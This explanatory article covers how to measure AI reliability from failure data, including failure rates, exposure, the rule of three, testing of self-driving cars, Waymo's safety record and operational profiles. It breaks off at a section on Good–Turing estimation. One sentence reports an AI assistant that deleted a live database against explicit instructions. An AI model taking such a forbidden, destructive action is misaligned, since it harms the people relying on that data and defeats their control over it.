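# Collecting real-world failure data to measure AI reliability

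## What reliability means for an AI system and how it is counted

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the methods for estimating it to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. Engineers later applied these methods to machinery, and researchers now apply them to AI systems, including self-driving cars, classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories), the language models behind chatbots, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

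The main obstacle to measuring how often an AI system fails is a lack of data. Researchers need records of its failures and of the use during which they occurred, but few have them. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: companies treat their records as proprietary, universities lack comparable test facilities, and developers tend to put accuracy and speed first.

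### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually grade an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and report the share it gets right. That figure resembles what manufacturers call quality, the fraction of units that meet the specification when they leave the factory. NIST calls quality a snapshot and reliability a "motion picture of the day-by-day operation". In its example, about 30% of fuel pumps of a type that runs 800 hours a year fail within five years. Unlike an accuracy score, that failure rate covers a stated period of use.

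An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. For example, two agents might both score 80% on ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same eight and fails the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of completing any of the ten on each attempt. Users of A can learn which two tasks to do themselves, but users of B can't because its failures follow no pattern. If a task is chosen at random and attempted five times, the chance that all five attempts succeed is 80% with A and 33% with B.

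Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a consistency score. They run each task repeatedly, take the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, which gives 1 for agent A and 0.36 for agent B. Using this and related scores on 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency, so the consistency score is not a probability of working without failure and can complement a failure rate but not replace it.

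Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that graded defects in images of solar cells. It performed well overall but poorly on mildly and moderately defective cells, which were rare in the data. A buyer whose panels had mostly mild defects would see accuracy well below the overall score.

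### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The reliability figure changes if any of these changes.

A failure is an event, defined in advance, in which the system does not do its intended job or does it in an unacceptable way. NIST leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer. Zheng and colleagues cite one study of self-driving cars that counted every return of control to the human driver and another that counted errors in the car's perception of its surroundings, so the same drive could yield very different totals. For agents, Pan and colleagues also count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. These categories would cover one incident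 listed by Rabanser and colleagues, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Two of the rules Pan and colleagues propose are harder to apply. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. But they concede that a model may write its reasoning after reaching its answer, so two reviewers could easily count different numbers of failures in the same log. They also count a response as a success if the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer. That seems right for a single request, but a system that declined every request would then be perfectly reliable, so the description of the job has to include how often the system may decline.

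The operating conditions in a reliability claim also need careful definition. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, count the training data as part of the operating environment, so an object absent from those data falls outside the conditions the system was built for. This explains many failures, but it is a poor way to define conditions in a claim, because a developer could then excuse any failure to recognise a pedestrian as out of scope. Passengers need the conditions described in terms of roads, weather and traffic, ideally with the share of use that falls in each (an operational profile).

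The evidence goes out of date when the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again after such a change, because the old results came from a different system.

### The case for real failures in real use

Hong and colleagues, statisticians at Virginia Tech, argue that properly demonstrating AI reliability requires capturing both real-world scenarios and real failure modes. A failure mode is a way of failing, such as missing a pedestrian or citing a source that does not exist. The rest of their programme starts from data on these failures. Statisticians fit models to the data to predict future failures, and engineers search the data for causes and improve the design.

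The word "together" matters because scenarios alone show what the system will meet but not what will go wrong, and a list of failures alone doesn't show whether they are frequent. The paper's data illustrate the second problem. In October 2021, Zheng and colleagues reviewed 126 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, and judged that 72 concerned reliability. Of those, 29 involved deaths or injuries. These figures show that the failures can be serious, but Zheng and colleagues warn against estimating probabilities from them, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported.

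Hong and colleagues propose a framework called SMART to organise the work. It begins with the *structure* of the system: its hardware, its software and how they interact with each other and with the surroundings. Next come the *metrics*, such as failures per mile, and the *analysis* of failure causes. *Reliability assessment* covers modelling, estimation and prediction, and *test planning* determines which further data to collect. In practice these steps repeat, because each cause that engineers find leads to a new design that needs new tests.

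### Exposure

A failure count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Dividing the count by the exposure gives the failure rate. The *Glossary* of the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a nuclear research lab with long experience tracking failures and exposure, requires a unit for every exposure. One example it gives is "reactor-critical-years", which leaves out the years when a reactor is idle.

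Calendar time is a poor basis for measuring the reliability of most AI systems because it doesn't show how much they were used. A parked self-driving car has no chance to misjudge a junction, and Hong and colleagues note that a car that drives 200 miles a day is more likely to show a failure than one that drives 20. They recommend counting miles for self-driving cars and calls for an algorithm. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or tool calls.

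The best unit of use for counting failures is one that brings roughly the same opportunity for failure each time. Counting failures per conversation would make a chatbot look worse just because its users talk to it for longer, and counting them per message would remove most of that effect. Where each request is a separate trial, engineers can instead state a probability of failure per request, as they do for a standby pump that must start on demand.

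Pan and colleagues judge that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure. If registries published the number of systems in service, with their task-hours or tool calls, researchers could turn many existing failure counts into rates.

### Six kinds of reliability data

The form of a record limits what researchers can estimate from it. The simplest form is whether an agent passed or failed a task. With enough of these results, researchers can use logistic regression to estimate how the chance of passing varies with recorded conditions (covariates), such as the software version.

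Count data give the number of failures in a batch or over a period. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, altered other photographs to fool it, and counted the misclassified images over repeated rounds of retraining.

Continuous scores are more common in AI than in traditional reliability work. Lian and colleagues used one in an experiment that also appears in Zheng and colleagues' review. Their score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member. They varied the proportions of three categories in the training data and collected 252 observations. Balanced training data generally gave better scores. Such a score measures how well a classifier performs when its data change, but it is close to a measure of accuracy unless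 it is combined with a measure of use.

Time to first failure takes use into account. For hardware, Min and colleagues cite the graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, where two types of error led to replacement. For software, Pan and colleagues cite the number of turns before a language model under adversarial questioning contradicts itself. Abrupt shifts of meaning in the conversation sharply raised the risk of contradiction.

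Data of this kind nearly always involve censoring, which means that observation ends before a failure. Suppose a tester holds five conversations, and the model contradicts itself in three of them, at turns 3, 5 and 6. The other two stop at turn 8 without a contradiction. Averaging only the three failures gives 4.7 turns, which is far too pessimistic because it ignores the 16 turns in the other two conversations. Counting those, the model failed three times in 30 turns, or about once in ten if the risk is the same at every turn. Standard methods account for censoring by using the probability of failing at the observed time for each unit that failed, and the probability of lasting at least as long as it was observed for each unit that did not.

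Most software keeps working after it fails, so its failures are recurrent events, like the disengagements that companies testing self-driving cars in California must report. The quantity to measure is the intensity, the failure rate at a given moment, which may rise or fall. NIST reserves "failure rate" for parts that fail once, but INL and most writers on AI also use it for repairable systems.

Degradation data record a gradual decline, such as the wear of a tyre, until it crosses a threshold that counts as failure. The AI equivalent would be a decline in a deployed model's accuracy, month by month, as the world grows less like its training data. Hong and colleagues expect such decline, but Zheng and colleagues had found no degradation data in AI reliability research by 2025. Regularly scoring one unchanged model on new, labelled cases from actual use would provide these data.

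When there is a choice, it is better to keep the more detailed record, because an analyst can reduce failure times to passes and fails, or a degradation path to a failure time, but can't reliably reverse either step.

### From a count to a rate

The simplest model of recurrent failures is the Poisson process with a constant rate. It assumes that failures arrive one at a time, that the rate λ stays the same throughout, and that what happens in one stretch of use has no bearing on the next. The probability of exactly d failures during an exposure t is then

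P(d) = (λt)^d × e^(−λt) / d!

With d = 0 this becomes e^(−λt), the probability of no failure at all, which is the reliability over that amount of use.

Suppose an agent makes 60,000 tool calls in a month and 12 of them fail by the agreed definition. The estimated rate is 12/60,000, or 0.2 failures per thousand calls. At that rate, the reliability is e^(−0.01), about 99%, over a job of 50 calls and e^(−0.2), about 82%, over 1,000 calls. With only 12 failures, however, the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.10 to 0.35 per thousand, which puts the reliability over 1,000 calls between 71% and 90%.

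It is unclear whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares each model's success on tasks with the time that people need for them. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

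In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the suggestion after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this type cannot show whether the rate falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a constant rate of 1 failure per hour and the other half a constant rate of 0.1, the pooled rate falls from 0.55 at the start to 0.11 after five hours, although the rate never changes within any task.

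Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish the two explanations, as they distinguished agents A and B. But this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps. Logs that record success or failure at fixed points within a task would let others check whether this also happens in real work. This matters in practice because, according to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

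### Laboratory, simulation and field

Laboratory tests give the experimenter control and are cheap for AI because most of it is software, but the conditions may differ from actual use. Simulators can recreate collisions and extreme weather without hurting anyone. Field data, the records of actual use, are the most representative but also the slowest and most expensive to collect.

Researchers can measure how far results carry over from one setting to another. Hong and colleagues report a comparison by Fremont and colleagues, who repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% led to unsafe behaviour on the track, so many of the simulator's warnings were false alarms. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% stayed safe, so the simulator missed a danger in about one in fifteen. The comparison did not measure how well the results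 carry over to public roads, where conditions are less controlled than on a track.

That step is even harder to check for agents. Pan and colleagues find many controlled tests, mostly on simulated tasks or with planted faults. They find that no field repository, including DR-AIR (founded by Zheng and colleagues), records each agent failure along with the exposure, software version, tools and permissions in force. With such records, researchers could estimate failure rates for agents in actual use and check whether a repair had lowered them.

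## How much failure-free use it takes to demonstrate reliability

A system that has not failed yet may still have a high failure rate, because a short run of successes can be luck. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the run gets longer. The rule of three is a simple formula for calculating an upper limit on the failure rate from the length of the run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system attempts n independent tasks and fails each with probability p. The chance that it succeeds at all n is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the system will succeed at ten tasks in a row 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence against a 10% failure rate. It would succeed at thirty in a row only 4% of the time.

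The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of n straight successes falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is 0.3%. This means that if p were above 0.3%, a run of 1,000 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

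Each observed failure raises the limit. With one failure in n tasks, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of *at most one* failure is 5%, which is about 4.7/n. With two failures, it is about 6.3/n. To support a limit of 0.3%, a test needs about 1,000 tasks with no failures, 1,600 with one, or 2,100 with two.

The tester has to choose one of these tests before starting. Someone who plans 1,000 tasks, sees one failure and then extends the test to 1,600 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure probability of 0.3% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

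The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. A thousand rewordings of one request to a chatbot mostly test the same ability, so they justify much less confidence than a thousand unrelated requests.

### How many miles for a self-driving car

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

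The same test takes far fewer miles for more frequent events. Police recorded 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so it takes 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

These figures are minimums because they assume no failures, and meeting them would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are slightly better takes much longer. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Their count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the gap of 11 deaths is barely large enough to be statistically significant. The actual count is as likely to be above 43 as below it, so the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting it requires 11 billion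 miles.

The expected gap in deaths grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the random variation grows only with their square root. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the miles needed to show it, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements are much easier to show. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles.

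The human rate is uncertain too. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) it has since stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the minimum distance drops from 275 million miles to 224 million.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, the computer scientists Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show that life-critical software fails as rarely as people want. Engineers often set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for aircraft systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

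A related calculation shows that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. Suppose that, before the test, every failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After n successes without a failure, the chance that the next n attempts will all succeed is only about one half. A year without failures would then give about even odds of a second such year, far less assurance than an airline or a regulator wants.

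The software may be that reliable, but no feasible test could prove it. Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. For example, 3,000 failure-free trials are enough to support a limit of one failure in 1,000.

### Using knowledge from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) show how to include that knowledge in a reliability assessment without making the result too optimistic.

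Their method is a form of Bayesian inference. An analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior. Analysts often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, and its shape can add assumptions that nobody has justified.

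Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less than a full prior curve. The assessor states a safety goal, their confidence that the car already meets it, and the lowest failure rate any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that least supports the claim, so any error is on the side of caution.

In the main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and the test only has to show that it is as safe as one. For a test without deaths, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% probability on the car being exactly 100 times safer and 10% on its death rate being just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is as safe as a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95%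 confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require.

The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence:

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the approach, which is that an assessor who is confident enough at the start does not need to test at all. The conclusion then depends on whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, or from a simple back-up system that can stop the car safely without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But the goal in the example is one death in about 9 billion miles, and they acknowledge that nobody yet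 knows how to justify such strong beliefs.

A single death also removes the advantage. By the same formula, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical method. The assessor said only that the car was *at least* 100 times safer, so it could be almost perfect. An almost perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so under the worst prior a death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one.

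### Choosing how many failures to permit

A test that permits no failures is the shortest that can support a given claim, but it will often reject a good system. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats test design as a trade-off between two risks. The consumer's risk is the probability that a system that passed is unacceptable, and the producer's risk is the probability that a system that failed was good enough.

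They work with disengagements, the events in which a test driver takes back control, using Waymo's reports to California from 2017 to 2019. In their example, a car driving 210 miles a day is unacceptable if it averages 1.6 or more disengagements per 100 days, and good enough if it averages 1.3 or fewer. A computer search tried many combinations of test length and permitted failures, kept those with a consumer's risk of at most 8.6%, and dropped any plan that another plan matched or beat on every other measure. Three of the remaining plans were:

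| Permitted failures | Total vehicle-days | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 687 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 15 | 965 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 21 | 1,302 | 9.9% | 76.3% |

A test that permits more failures is fairer to the producer but must run longer. With no failures permitted, the chance of passing drops to about 25% and the producer's risk rises to about 31%. With 50 permitted, the chance of passing exceeds 90%, but the test takes 2,833 vehicle-days.

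These plans also depend on prior knowledge. A car exactly at the unacceptable rate would have about 21 disengagements in 1,302 days, so it would pass the longest test in the table more than half the time. The consumer's risk is low mainly because Waymo's earlier record suggests that its cars probably disengage less often than that. A new company without such a record could not claim the same risk from the same plan.

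Zheng and colleagues also plan tests for a system that is still improving. With five cars and a consumer's risk of at most 13%, one plan runs for 157 days and allows 11 failures, and another runs for 252 days and allows 19. The longer plan reduces the producer's risk from 14.4% to 6.0%. For both plans, they assume that the cars will keep improving along the curve fitted to past data.

Such tests are practical because disengagements are common. Even the unacceptable rate is one per 13,000 miles, about 7,000 times the rate of road deaths. But a disengagement is only an indirect sign of danger, and a company could lower its rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

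### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a driverless taxi service that has now covered enough miles to compare its safety with that of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than among human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's website applies the same methods to newer data, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

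Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with a reported injury, and Waymo's cars had about 180, a reduction of 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 85%). For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 and 3, a reduction of 95% (95% confidence interval 85% to 99%). The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

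The reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
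| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least because Waymo can do less to prevent other drivers from hitting its cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

All these results depend on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, while a collision involving Waymo usually includes only one Waymo car. Nationally, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per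 million miles. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data don't record it. It also includes drunk and tired drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study allows a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

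Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, so their study is an important check on Waymo's own research. They read the description of every reported crash of a highly automated vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and 900,509 in about 222 billion miles driven by humans. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76%.

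IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS counted all crashes worth reporting, not only those with injuries. It also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusts for its heavy use of the busiest districts. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% *higher*, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

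A record with no failures can still be weak evidence of reliability. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage and no federal rule requires them to. Its researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without the mileage it is hard to judge how safe those cars were. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. If automation prevents junction crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share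 of the remaining crashes. The results match Waymo's pattern, but we cannot tell from the mix whether the total number of crashes rose or fell.

Deaths remain too rare to compare. The IIHS data contain no fatal crash, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death only rule out rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. It may soon have enough, because it reported in 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, whereas Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving 22 million miles a year. At that pace Waymo would pass 580 million miles, enough for a good chance of detecting an 80% reduction in deaths, around the end of 2027. Researchers would also need a death rate for human drivers on the same kinds of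 roads, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

### When the software changes

Evidence about an AI system goes out of date when the developer changes the system, and Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software.

Waymo defends combining the versions because splitting the data would leave too little in each part, and because recent miles make up most of the total. It adds that researchers routinely combine data from several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking. Combining the versions is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. The safety of the next release is a separate question, which Waymo addresses with its own checks beforehand.

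Zhao and colleagues consider why evidence from earlier versions of the software might still count. If a separate back-up system prevents most accidents and does not change, the overall accident rate could stay about the same while the main software evolves. But they point out that new software makes different mistakes, which the back-up system may handle less well.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of updates from past trends. They used software reliability growth models, which assume that engineers fix faults as failures reveal them, and which project the resulting improvement forward. They applied several of these models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months and compared each forecast with the distance the cars then drove before the next disengagement. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model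 for its past errors, the forecasts agreed more closely, and the best estimate was that the cars had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

The forecast is useful for planning tests, but it cannot establish that the latest version is safe. If an update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would not change until failures began to appear. Zhao and colleagues suggest using such forecasts as prior knowledge about the current version, and confirming or correcting them with new test results.

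A large fleet could now test each major release for serious injuries almost from scratch. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a release has a lower rate. Waymo drives that far in less than four weeks, and a release as safe as Waymo's average so far would pass about 85% of the time. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout. Waymo's public files divide its mileage by place but not by software version. If they divided it by both, outside researchers could run the serious-injury test themselves and measure how much an update changes the crash rate.

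## Recording the conditions an AI system meets in use

Most systems fail more often in some situations than in others, so a failure rate measured in one place may not hold in another. An operational profile lists the situations in which a system is used and the share of use in each. An engineer can combine a profile with the failure rate for each situation to calculate the overall rate that a particular group of users will experience.

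John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, set out the method for software in 1993. Musa (1999) used the example of Fone Follower, a service that forwards telephone calls. Answered voice calls to customers without a pager make up 18% of its operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines a profile as a complete set of operations, so the shares in the full list add up to 100%.

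The shares matter because the number of faults in a program doesn't reliably indicate how often it fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent about 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

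### Calculating an overall failure rate

The overall rate is a weighted sum. If each situation makes up a share w of use, and the system fails in it at a rate p, then

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a driverless taxi gets stuck on 0.1% of trips in clear weather, 1% in rain and 10% in snow. Its overall failure rate depends on where it drives:

| | Clear | Rain | Snow | Overall failure rate |
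|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test programme | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.36% |
| Dry city | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.28% |
| Snowy city | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.35% |

The car and its software are the same in every row, but the test result is almost five times too high for the dry city and far too low for the snowy one.

Reweighting means recalculating a test result with the weights of actual use, and it is only as accurate as the failure rates measured for each condition. Suppose a test of 10,000 trips had 6 failures in clear weather, 30 in rain and 100 in snow. With only six failures, the true rate in clear weather could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.22%. That uncertainty alone puts the dry city's overall rate between 0.22% and 0.39%. More test trips in clear weather would narrow that range.

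Reweighting also works only for situations the test included. As Zhao points out, weights cannot replace missing observations, so a test without fog cannot show how the car behaves in fog. "Snow" also has to mean the same thing in the test and in use. If the test drivers drove in light snow and customers drive in blizzards, the 10% rate is too low.

Language models have a similar problem, because their answers can change with the wording or layout of a request. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile that lists only topics would miss this variation, so Zhao proposes also recording how often users phrase a request in each way.

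*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the mix of tasks can matter when choosing between models. The researchers gave two sets of reading questions to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models that are now old. GPT-4o answered 91% of the first set correctly but only 55% of the second, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If 10% of a user's requests were like the second set and the rest like the first, GPT-4o would fail on 13% of them and Sonnet 4.5 on 11%, so the choice of model would hardly matter. If 90% were like the second set, the failure rates would be 41% and 15%. These mixes are illustrations, as the researchers had no measurements of actual use.

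### How to build a profile

The most direct way to build a profile is to log each use and the conditions around it. For a chatbot that answers billing questions, Zhao suggests recording the type of billing problem, the language, the customer's circumstances and the documents the system retrieved. The log should also show which requests came from the same customer or incident, so an analyst does not treat them as independent.

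Each extra condition multiplies the number of possible situations. Ten conditions with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, most of which will never appear in the log. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* describes the same growth in driving tests and concludes that exhaustive testing is not feasible. The categories therefore have to be broad enough to contain data but narrow enough that the failure rate varies little within them.

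Where logging everything is too expensive, reviewers can label a random sample. A sample of 1,000 conversations estimates a share of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. A type of request that makes up 0.1% of use would appear about once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Zhao recommends collecting extra examples of rare requests with serious consequences, as long as the analyst corrects for having chosen them more often. User complaints and ratings can't replace a random sample, because only some users send them.

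Developers of self-driving cars catalogue the types of scenario that occur in driving, such as another car cutting in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) measures how much of a set of driving data such a catalogue covers. The data came from drone footage of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. A program searched it for ten types of scenario and found over 200,000 examples.

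At least one of the ten types applied during about 75% of the recorded time. In the other 25%, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding a type for driving with no vehicle ahead raised the coverage to 100%. The catalogue then accounts for everything in the footage, but the footage may not contain everything a car will meet. For example, footage from six stretches of motorway cannot show what happens at a city junction. De Gelder and colleagues address this by checking the data against a list of conditions the car should handle. To serve as a profile, the catalogue also needs the frequency of each type.

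**Summaries of chatbot use.** Privacy is the main obstacle to recording how people use chatbots, because the most informative record is the full text of their requests, which may contain personal details. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations without personal details and to group similar summaries. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations.

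OpenAI also used automated classification for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the most comprehensive source on the subject. It covers about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, requests for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming 4.2%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, so a profile from the start of the study would have been out of date by the end. The sample leaves out business accounts, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data.

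Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and a million exchanges with software that other companies had built on Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the first sample and 44% of the second. Anthropic and OpenAI classify requests differently, but the contrast with ChatGPT's 4.2% suggests that how people use one service is a poor guide to how they use another.

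Neither study measured how often the answers were wrong. Benchmarks do measure errors, but on tasks whose share of actual use is unknown. With users' consent, a company could ask reviewers to grade a random sample of conversations in each category. Researchers could then calculate a failure rate for actual use and recalculate it for any other group of users whose usage profile they knew.

### Estimating what has not been seen

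A log of 10,000 taxi trips will probably not contain every situation that the cars will ever meet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future trips that will be of a type absent from the log:

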